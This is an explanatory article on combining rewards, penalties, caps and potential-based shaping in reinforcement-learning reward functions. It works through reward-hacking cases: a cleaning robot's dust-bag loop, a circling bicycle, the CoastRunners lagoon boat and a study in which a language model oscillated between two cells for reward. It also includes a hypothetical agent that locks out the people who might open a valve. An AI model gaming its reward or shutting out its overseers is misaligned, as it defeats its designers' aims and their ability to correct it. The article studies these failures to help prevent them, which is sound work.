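# Combining Rewards, Penalties and Caps in Reinforcement-Learning Reward Functions

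## How a reward function combines rewards, penalties and limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to maximize a numerical score by trial and error rather than by being shown the right actions. After the agent acts, it receives a number, and the training algorithm makes the actions that came before higher numbers more likely. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and the language models behind chat assistants.

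A reward function is a rule that gives the agent a number after each step or each finished answer. Designers rarely want only one thing. They may want a car that arrives quickly without hitting anyone, or an assistant that is both useful and safe. Training can only increase a single number, so designers combine their goals into one by adding points for what they like, subtracting points for what they dislike, deciding how much each item counts, and sometimes limiting how much an item can earn. Small changes to these choices can produce very different behaviour, and much of the arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

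### A robot that cleans three rooms

Suppose a household robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its designer gives it 1 point for each room it cleans and subtracts 2 points for each thing it breaks. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here an hour of cleaning. At each step, the robot reads its sensors, acts and receives a reward, which is 0 on most steps. Training changes the robot's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

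Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, averaged over many episodes because outcomes vary by chance. The reward for any one step hardly matters by itself. Suppose the designer also subtracts 0.05 points per step for battery use, and the attic is ten steps up the stairs. Each step of the climb scores worse than standing still, but the whole climb loses 0.5 points and cleaning the attic earns 1, so climbing is the better policy.

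Adding up rewards this way can also favor behavior the designer doesn't want. Suppose the robot earns a point whenever a room goes from dirty to clean. It earns 3 points for cleaning each of the three rooms once. If it empties its dust bag onto the kitchen floor and vacuums up the dust, and does this 20 times, it earns 20. Each point is for something the designer wants, so the problem appears only in the total.

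Most return formulas also shrink rewards that arrive late. They multiply a reward that comes k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and with γ = 0.99 it keeps about 90%. If the robot can have 1 point now or 2 points in ten steps, the delayed reward is worth 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99, so taking the point now is better in the first case and waiting is better in the second. Penalties shrink in the same way. If a careless turn dislodges a vase that falls ten steps later, a 2-point penalty for the fall counts as only 0.70 at the moment of the turn when γ is 0.9. The discount factor therefore acts as another weight, though it is seldom listed as one.

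### Weights work as exchange rates

The usual reward function is a weighted sum:

r = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + wₙ·xₙ

Each x is something the designer can measure (rooms cleaned, objects broken, energy used) and each w is its weight. A penalty is a term whose value is negative. Some terms serve only to speed up learning, such as a small reward for moving towards the next dirty room. Adding them is called reward shaping. It can change what the agent learns to do, except in one special form, potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

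Because the return is a sum of rewards, a policy's expected return combines the expected total of each reward component using the same weights as the reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a general form of this calculation, which counts how often a policy takes each action in each situation, discounting later occasions, then multiplies each count by the reward for that action in that situation and adds the results. The expected return is therefore linear in the reward, so changing one component's weight changes a fixed policy's expected return in proportion to that component's expected total.

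A careful policy for the robot cleans two rooms in the hour and breaks nothing, while a hasty one cleans all three and breaks one thing.

| Points per room | Charge per breakage | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of policies cannot change. Changing the ratio of the weights can change the ranking. For example, if a room adds a and a breakage subtracts b, the hasty policy wins when 3a − b > 2a, or a > b. The weights determine how many rooms make up for one broken vase, even if the designer picks them casually.

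Rescaling the whole reward function doesn't change the best policy, but it may prevent training from reaching it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained language models and found that very large rewards hamper the critic, an auxiliary network that learns to predict returns, and that the critic's errors then lead to overly aggressive changes in the policy.

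### Proxies and reward hacking

The robot's owner wants a clean, undamaged house. The owner could walk through it each afternoon and score its condition. That score would be a task metric, which measures what the designer wants and is kept separate from the reward used in training. Nobody can inspect the house after every one of several million training steps, so the designer rewards a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the real aim, such as how little dirt the robot's camera detects.

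Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the term familiar in AI safety with examples about a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it might make more messes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, which normally tracks how much it cleans, it might pour the bleach down the drain.

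Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives the higher return to one and the true reward, which represents the designer's real aim, gives the higher return to the other. In their example, a house has three rooms, and cleaning each one has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable. Any set of rooms that scores higher under this proxy has at least as high a true reward, since the kitchen can make up for at most one missing room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while their true rewards are 1 and 2.

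Slightly wrong weights can also reverse a ranking. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points and the proxy gives 1 for each, no ranking is reversed. But if the kitchen's true value rises from 2 to 3, the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, 3 to 2.5, while the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the pair. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single thing that stays in.

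The proxy that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but the true reward gives them 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

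This standard is very demanding because a proxy fails if it reverses the order of any two policies, even two that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive and argues that a useful definition has to consider whether the reward was a reasonable proxy to begin with, and has to set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. That seems closer to how people use the term. The strict definition is still useful as a warning that inspecting the formula will almost never rule out hacking.

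### Ways to limit what a term can earn

The history of reward capping in AI safety starts with Amodei and colleagues, who included it among ten preliminary defences against reward hacking. In some cases, they wrote, "simply capping the maximum possible reward may be an effective solution". A cap would make strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff unattractive. If a fault in the scoring software gave a cleaning robot 1,000 points on one attempt in a hundred, trying to trigger the fault would be worth 10 points on average, against 3 for cleaning the house. If no reward could exceed 5, trying to trigger it would be worth 0.05.

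They also noted that a cap does nothing about the robot that closes its eyes, because its reward at each step is ordinary. They added that the cap might have to apply to total reward rather than to reward per time step. In the dust-bag loop, for example, each reward is a single point, so a cap on individual rewards would never take effect.

Designers now have several kinds of limit to choose from.

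- A ceiling replaces any single reward above a set value with that value, and a floor does the same at the lower end. With a ceiling of 5, rewards of 6 and 6,000 both count as 5.
- A cumulative cap limits the total that a quantity can earn in an episode. If room points stop at 3, the dust-bag loop earns no more than honest cleaning, although it may still earn its 3 points sooner.
- A saturating function passes the reward through a curve that flattens out. On the S-shaped sigmoid curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), going from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 and going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so more is always better but soon hardly matters.
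- A constraint is a condition that an average quantity must stay above, below or at a threshold, for instance at most one breakage in every two episodes.

Constraints can specify policies that fixed weights cannot. With the careful and hasty policies above, the best way to meet the one-in-two limit is to be hasty on half of all days, which gives 2.5 rooms and 0.5 breakages on average. No pair of weights makes this mixture the only best choice. If the reward for a room is larger than the penalty for a breakage, it is best to be hasty every day, and if it is smaller, it is best to be careful every day. If the two are equal, every mixture of the two policies scores the same.

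Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number normally doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, but it can if a limit stays fixed. For example, if an agent gains 1 per room and loses 0.5 per breakage, a hasty agent that finishes three rooms and breaks one object scores 2.5, and a careful agent that finishes two rooms and breaks nothing scores 2. If both weights are multiplied by twenty but single rewards are still capped at 5, each room adds 5 instead of 20, while the breakage subtracts 10. The careful agent then scores higher, 10 to 5. The limits therefore have to be rescaled along with the weights.

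### Rewards for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible next tokens. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, so it can already write when they begin adjusting it with reinforcement learning.

Most of what is described above becomes simpler for chat models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard set-up in which one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode, the reward arrives once, for the finished answer, and there is usually no discounting. The return is therefore a single score, rather than a sum of thousands of small rewards as it is for a robot. Tasks with several turns or tools bring back some of the multi-step structure.

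In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources for the score, all of them proxies. For mathematics, a simple program can check the final answer against the known one. This rule-based reward is often a sum of one term for a correct answer and another for putting it in the required format. Where correct answers can take many forms, a second language model can judge them. For qualities that no rule captures, such as helpfulness, developers use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers.

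To build a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model so that the difference between its scores for the two answers predicts the choice. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modeled as the sigmoid of A's score minus B's. If A scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it in about 73% of comparisons, and if it scores 2 points higher, in about 88%. Because the formula uses only the difference, the scores have no natural zero, and a cap of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing what a typical answer scores.

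Reward models are fallible in ways that training finds. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping more, and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Pushing a proxy up past the point where it still improves the task metric is overoptimization. The standard protection is one more penalty, on drifting away from the model as it was when reinforcement learning began:

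objective = average reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. To estimate it, the training program samples answers from the current model, subtracts each answer's log probability under the starting model from its log probability under the current model, and averages the differences. If an answer has probability 0.2 under the current model and 0.02 under the starting model, it contributes log 10, or about 2.3. With a weight β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points. The penalty is largest for answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written, which are also the kind a reward model has seen least often. In the training set-up that Fu and colleagues describe, the program applies the penalty at every token but adds the reward model's score only at the last one.

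Lambert derives the policy that maximises this objective. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power of reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. β is another exchange rate, this time between reward and resemblance to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, and that answer earns 1 point while all others earn 0. The best policy gives it 23% of the time with β = 1, about 45% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Doubling both the reward and β changes nothing, because only their ratio enters the formula.

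Most training with reward models still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result, and that recent projects with rule-based rewards, which a program can check, have dropped it. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

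## A simulated bicycle that was paid for progress but not charged for retreat

Unlike a chat model, a simulated vehicle usually begins reinforcement learning with no skill. If its designers reward only the finished task, the agent has nothing to learn from until it completes the task by luck. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, and one of the best-known failures of this reward shaping involves a bicycle.

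Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They trained balance first, and counted it as learned once the bicycle stayed up for 1,000 seconds. A beginner will almost never ride a kilometre in the right direction by accident, so they then rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but did not penalise it for driving away.

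The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a passage in which Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their own reward function had rewarded this. The bicycle earned reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the half that took it back. On a 50-metre circle the distance to the goal varies by 100 metres, so at one point per metre of progress a lap would earn 100 points, and ten laps would earn as much as riding the whole kilometre.

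Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, report a similar failure in a football-playing agent. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in football, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the rewards for touches add up until they outweigh the reward for scoring. If a goal earned 10 points and a touch 0.1, an agent that touched the ball 200 times would earn as much as one that scored twice. An agent in a boat-racing game later showed the same pattern.

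### A goal ten metres away

Suppose the goal is 10 metres from the start, and the bicycle gets 1 point for each metre it gains and loses nothing for each metre it retreats. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points. Riding 4 metres towards the goal and then returning to the start earns 4 points. Subtracting 1 point for each metre lost would reduce the total for that loop to zero.

| Ride | Pay for metres gained | Pay for metres gained, charge for metres lost |
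|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10 | 10 |
| One loop, then to the goal | 14 | 10 |
| Five loops, ending at the start | 20 | 0 |

With the charge in place, every loop sums to zero, whatever its shape.

A bonus for reaching the goal would not have fixed the first reward function. With 100 extra points at the goal, the direct ride earns 110, but 28 loops earn 112. A time penalty does not necessarily help either. In Klassen's toy version, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward nets 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 point per pair of steps indefinitely by moving back and forth.

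### Why the route stops mattering

Ng and colleagues generalised the charge for retreat. Give every state (the agent's whole situation, such as the bicycle's position, speed and tilt) a number Φ, called its potential, which is a rough guess at how good it is to be there. For the bicycle, minus the distance to the goal will do: −10 at the start, −6 at the turning point and 0 at the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the shaping reward

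F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, going from 10 metres to 9 earns −9 − (−10) = 1, and going back earns −1, which is the rule in the table's right-hand column.

To see what F adds to a return, take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and discount each step's shaping reward as usual:

- Step one contributes γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step two, multiplied by γ, contributes γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁).
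- Step three, multiplied by γ², contributes γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂).

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the sum is γ³·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) for an episode of T steps. If the last state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is 10 for the bicycle whether it rode straight, looped five times or fell over.

The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and cannot change their order. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal, just as the best policy stays the best. The same reasoning applies from any state s in the middle of an episode, because shaping lowers the value of every action available there by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

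The γ inside F is easy to leave out, and omitting it reopens the loophole. Suppose returns discount at 0.9 per step and the designer rewards the plain difference in potential. A two-step loop that gains 4 metres and then loses them earns 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4, and the bicycle can repeat it. With the γ included, the loop earns 1.9, but standing still at the start for two steps earns the same, so the bicycle gains nothing by riding the loop.

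Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, and the designer needs to know more about the environment to rule this out. Some published reward functions for self-driving cars contain shaping terms without this form. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result from 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

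### What happens when the episode ends

The cancellation needs a potential of zero in every state where an episode can end. Suppose the bicycle starts at a potential of −10 and falls 3 metres from the goal, where the designer has left the potential at −3. With γ = 1, the shaping total is 7, whereas a fall at 8 metres gives 2. An agent that cannot reach the goal therefore gets a higher return by crashing near it.

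Setting the potential to zero at the moment of the fall restores the total of 10 in both cases. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule also applies when the training program cuts off an episode after a fixed number of steps. This case is easy to forget because the task itself has not ended.

An awkward side effect is that the agent receives 8 points when the bicycle falls at 8 metres, because its potential jumps from −8 to 0. The shaping rewards balance out over the episode, but an inexperienced agent sees a large reward for crashing. Müller and Kudenko warn that large shaping rewards at the end of episodes can draw the agent towards any ending, or drive it away from all of them, including the goal. The reason to finish at the goal instead of somewhere else has to come from the original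 reward, because shaping cannot supply it.

Their later method therefore keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9 and gives 1 point for reaching the goal. The agent loses its accumulated potential on the last step, but its net reward is still at least 0.1.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

The argument so far has covered the returns of policies, but not whether a training algorithm finds the best policy or how quickly. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that each action will lead to. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for these algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding the potential to the initial estimates and then training on the original reward. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning.

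Müller and Kudenko show how poorly shaping can work with an agent that has to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They used an ideal potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy. With it, every optimal move earns 0 and every other move earns less. When the agent's value estimates all started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at 1, it had to try every action, perhaps several times, to find out which were poor. When they started at −1, any mediocre move it tried early looked good by comparison, and it stuck with that move. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps when the estimates started at 1 or −1.

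Discounting can also give individual rewards the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, if the bicycle is at its full distance of 1,000 metres and rides 5 metres the wrong way in one step, it earns 0.99 × (−1,005) + 1,000 = 5.05 points. Riding 5 metres the right way earns 14.95, so the right way is still better, but an agent that has only tried the wrong way has received a positive reward for it. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential has some version of this problem when there is discounting. If the potentials are positive, small improvements earn negative rewards.

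The best recent test in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks replace the table of estimates, comes from finance. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained agents to act as a broker in a trading game for which mathematicians had already worked out the best action in every situation, so they could use the exact optimal value as the potential. They trained five agents on the original reward and five on the shaped one, in matched pairs, for four million steps each. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in three of the five pairs. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but one might have expected a perfect potential to do much better.

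Wong and Campajola concluded that the networks could represent the right actions but did not learn them from reward. They tested whether the critic, the network that predicts returns, could identify the better of two nearby actions, using simulations to check its choices. It was right 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance. Shaping also made the rewards about 75% noisier from step to step. In a separate run, they multiplied the original reward by 100, and all five agents did worse.

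*RECREG* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety rules, reports that an automatic form of potential-based shaping made learning less stable in a small grid world, and that the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the same shaping led the agent to the safest available policy, which earned no reward.

The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work by Adamczyk and colleagues, who use the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential and report faster training across a suite of Atari games. The potential then changes during training. The theorem allows this, but the survey notes a feedback loop, because the estimate shapes the experience that updates it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only a marginal gain in training speed for a simulated humanoid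 learning to run. However, the potential-based terms were easier to tune, because they tolerated changes in their weights much better than ordinary shaping terms did.

The guarantee is perhaps most useful when the source of the guidance is unreliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) ask a small vision-language model which of two images of a simulated robot is closer to the goal, then train a network on the answers. An earlier method used such a network directly as the reward, so its mistakes became part of the task. Müller and Kudenko use it as the potential, so mistakes can slow learning but don't change the best policy. They report faster learning on simulated manipulation and kitchen tasks, even with a small model that often labels images wrongly.

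Researchers who train language models have used the same formula but rely less on the theory behind it. *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in estimated potential to assign credit for the outcome of a long task to individual turns. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the idea to motivate a signal that is positive while a proof is still valid, negative at the first error and zero afterwards. The paper treats the potential as a model of good feedback and claims no guarantee, because the true value of a half-written proof is unknown.

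### A wrong reward stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves whatever behavior the original reward makes optimal, even if that behavior is unintended. Adding a well-chosen potential to the cleaning robot's reward would leave the dust-bag loop optimal and might help the robot discover it sooner. Shaping could fix the bicycle's reward because the reward for reaching the goal was sound and only the added progress term was flawed.

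In medicine, the original reward is often doubtful. *medR* (2026), on learning treatment policies from hospital records, starts from a reward based on whether the patient died, and notes that the theorem is useful only if that signal already defines ideal care. The method therefore deliberately gives up the invariance. It still uses potentials to indicate how a patient's health is changing, but builds the reward from them, so the choice of potential affects which treatment counts as best.

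## A boat-race game and the effect of a cap on points

CoastRunners, a computer game about racing boats, had a deeper fault than the bicycle's reward function, because its scoring gave no points for racing.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers came across the problem after adding CoastRunners to an internal benchmark of racing games for measuring how well agents learned. Most CoastRunners players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go along with racing well and used the score as the reward.

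The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

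DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which would make the boat example similar to the bicycle example. By OpenAI's account, though, the score was the whole reward, so there was no sounder underlying reward for a better shaping term to preserve. In its post, OpenAI suggested imitating human players, having people judge some of the agent's runs, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. It did not discuss a cap.

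### Which total to cap

Suppose a race lasts 100 steps. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits a 10-point target every 5 steps and earns 200 points. A boat that finishes the race earns 100 points for finishing and 50 from targets on the way, for a total of 150, so circling is the better policy. The designer can cap either the target points or the total.

| Cumulative cap | Circling | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
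| None | 200 | 150 |
| 50 on target points | 50 | 150 |
| 120 on the total | 120 | 120 |

If the cap applies to target points, finishing the race earns 100 more points than not finishing. If it applies to the total, the agent has no reason to prefer either, unless it discounts later rewards, in which case it will prefer whichever reaches 120 points sooner.

No other cap on the total would do better, because the two boats tie under any cap below 150 and the circling boat wins under any cap above 150. Capping the total lowers any score above the cap to the cap, so it can turn one run's lead into a tie but never reverse it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests capping total reward, which is only half right for the boat, since the cap has to apply over the whole episode but only to the target points.

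Finishing the race scores more than circling alone for any cap on target points below 150, but a boat may have time to do both. With a cap of 80, it could hit three extra targets in the lagoon and then finish, for 180 points. With a cap of 50, a detour adds nothing because the boat already earns 50 target points on the intended route.

As with the bicycle, a larger finishing bonus is an unreliable fix, because the bonus needed grows with the length of the race. A bonus of 160 would make finishing worth more than circling over 100 steps, but over 200 steps it would have to exceed 350. The cap of 50 works for a race of any length. A ceiling of 10 on single rewards would make the problem worse, because it would cut the finishing bonus from 100 to 10 without changing the rewards for targets.

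### A race that a cap on points cannot repair

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test tasks on grids like chess boards. Each task has a visible reward and a hidden task metric, called the performance function, and in some tasks the two differ on purpose. With some tuning, two deep-learning agents of the time learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the performance function.

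One of the tasks is a boat race around a square track with four arrow tiles that point clockwise. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the task to study trained networks and sets out its rules. The boat loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The hidden score rewards each clockwise move and penalises each move the other way. A boat can keep gaining points by stepping onto one arrow and back again, while its hidden score returns to zero each time.

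Arrow tiles and plain tiles alternate on the track, so a boat completing laps nets 2 points, loses 1, nets 2 again, and so on. A boat stepping on and off one arrow gets the same sequence, so the two behaviours earn equal returns at every discount factor and under every cap on arrow points. To give them different returns, the designer has to change what earns the points, for instance by awarding points for an arrow only after the boat has crossed the other three.

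Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models this race as a text picture of the grid, without stating the goal or the scoring. Each model played 100 episodes of 50 steps and could see its last 4 steps. GPT-5-mini averaged 12.66 on the hidden measure. In one run, it began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36 and continued even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.42, close to the 50 that a boat moving clockwise at every step would score.

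That contrast is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. GPT-5-mini's visible reward was only 9.43, against 24.07 for the model that did laps, so it may have failed to work out the task. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, which suggests that part of the problem was not being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models on the gridworlds with reinforcement learning. The visible reward rose but the hidden score did not, because the models settled on a behavior that earned a little reward before they had tried the better one.

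### Why the agent needs to see its running total

Reinforcement-learning algorithms normally assume that the reward for an action depends on the present state, not on how the agent got there. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) calls this the Markovian property and suggests that tasks without it may be the norm in practice. A cumulative cap breaks the assumption. With a cap of 50, the same target in the same place earns 10 points for a boat that already has 40 target points, but nothing for a boat that already has 50. The agent cannot tell these situations apart if its observation does not include the running total.

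A small example shows what the missing number costs. Suppose one circuit of the lagoon takes 5 steps at 1 point each and earns 10 points, until the cap of 50 stops the payments. An agent that sees its total goes round five times, nets 50 − 25 = 25 points and leaves for the finish. An agent that cannot see it has to follow the same rule every time it passes the exit. If it always leaves, it nets 0, and if it always stays, it loses 5 points per circuit after the fifth and never finishes. It can do a little better by choosing at random. If it stays with probability q each time, it completes a kth circuit with probability qᵏ, and its average is

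10·(q + q² + q³ + q⁴ + q⁵) − 5·(q + q² + q³ + …)

The best value of q is close to 0.75, which gives 7.9 points, less than a third of what the better-informed agent earns.

The cap also invalidates the calculation that Skalse and colleagues use, which works from average counts of a policy's actions. A boat that always collects 50 target points can have the same average counts as one that collects 100 in half its races and none in the rest. Under a cap of 50, however, the first averages 50 points and the second 25.

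The agent does not need to remember everything that has happened. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for a family of goals that concern the total reward, some best policy depends only on the current state and the reward accumulated so far. It also shows that rounding the accumulated reward to a limited set of values loses little. For the boat, the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are enough, so the agent has six times as many situations to learn about.

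With discounting, the running total needs an adjustment. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the total the agent's stock and update it after each reward by the rule

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing past earnings by the discount factor γ converts them to their value at the present step. With γ = 0.9, 9 points earned on the previous step count as 10 now. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could finish the video game Pong with any of a range of scores, and they chose the score by setting the stock. An agent that only maximised its score could not do this.

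### Caps, diminishing returns and target bands

A cap is one of several ways to reduce the incentive to collect ever more of something. Under diminishing returns, each additional unit earns less than the last but always earns something. A target band subtracts points for too little or too much. The table shows all three applied to the boat's target points. The diminishing-returns column uses 50·log₂(1 + x/50), where x is the number of target points collected, and the band subtracts 1 point for every target point below 40 or above 60.

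| Target points collected | Cap at 50 | Diminishing returns | Band from 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 116 | −140 |
| 400 | 50 | 158 | −340 |

With 100 points for finishing, the finishing boat earns 150, 150 and 100 under the three rules, and in each case it beats a boat that circles for 100 steps. If the race lasts 200 steps, the circling boat collects 400 target points, which are worth 158 under diminishing returns, so circling wins again. Diminishing returns only delay this outcome, because the curve keeps rising as the boat collects more points.

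Diminishing returns do help when an agent has several aims. With a plain weighted sum, the best policy is often to pursue whichever aim yields the most reward per unit of effort and ignore the rest. If returns diminish, a neglected aim becomes the more rewarding one, so the best policy spreads effort across the aims. The drawback is again that rewards depend on history, since the value of the next unit depends on how many the agent already has. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, show that finding even an approximately best policy for such rewards is hard in general, including in problems small enough to list every state. Their practical algorithm trains the agent to take the largest immediate gain.

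Once the boat reaches a cap, it earns nothing more from targets but also loses nothing by knocking over another hundred, whereas a band gives it a reason to stop by penalizing the excess. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that bands suit needs like food and water, where excess harms what the agent was trying to secure, and that diminishing returns suit open-ended aims such as business performance. Biologists call the regulation of such needs homeostasis. Pihlakas adds that penalties for leaving a safe range should grow much faster than linearly with distance from it, so that no amount of success elsewhere can make up for a large violation.

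### Making the capped amount more certain

A cap limits how much an agent can gain, but an agent that maximises its average return can still gain by making the capped amount more certain. Suppose the boat scores its 50 target points in 99% of races and none in the rest, for an average of 49.5. If ramming the other boats out of the lagoon raises the chance to 99.9%, the average becomes 49.95, and the agent would ram them to gain 0.45 points. A band has the same weakness. An agent that must keep the water in a tank between two marks can always add another sensor or backup pump to make success more certain, or lock out the people who might open the valve.

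In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to bring about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. A capped goal is still a fixed goal, so adding a cap does not by itself stop this result from applying.

Pihlakas argues that bounded goals weaken the incentive for extreme actions by lowering the stakes. In the example, extreme measures can add at most 0.5 points, so a 1-point penalty for ramming is enough to stop it. Without the cap, the penalty would have to exceed whatever ramming could earn. But the cap only helps with harms that the designer thought to penalise. If the formula doesn't penalise an action, the agent should take it whether it gains 0.45 points or a thousandth of that.

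The agent could also choose at random among the top few per cent of policies instead of always taking the best one. Skalse and colleagues describe this method, called quantilization, which comes from Taylor (2016). If 1 in every 10,000 ordinary policies involves ramming, and the agent picks at random from the best 1% of them, the chance of ramming is at most 1 in 100, even if every ramming policy is in that 1%. This limits the risk, but the agent gives up some reward.

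A related approach keeps the agent close to a reference policy whose behaviour the designer already understands. Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents a theorem that guarantees an improvement in the true reward if the proxy reward rises by enough to outweigh a penalty for departing from the reference. Laidlaw recommends the chi-squared divergence over the usual KL penalty. If the new policy takes an action a thousand times as often as the reference does, that action counts as log 1,000, or about 6.9, in the KL calculation and as roughly 1,000 in the chi-squared calculation. Laidlaw also recommends comparing the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions. A boat that turns the wheel slightly further left than usual at each step hardly differs from an ordinary racer in any one action, but it spends the whole race in the lagoon. In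 five test environments, the method did better than existing penalties.

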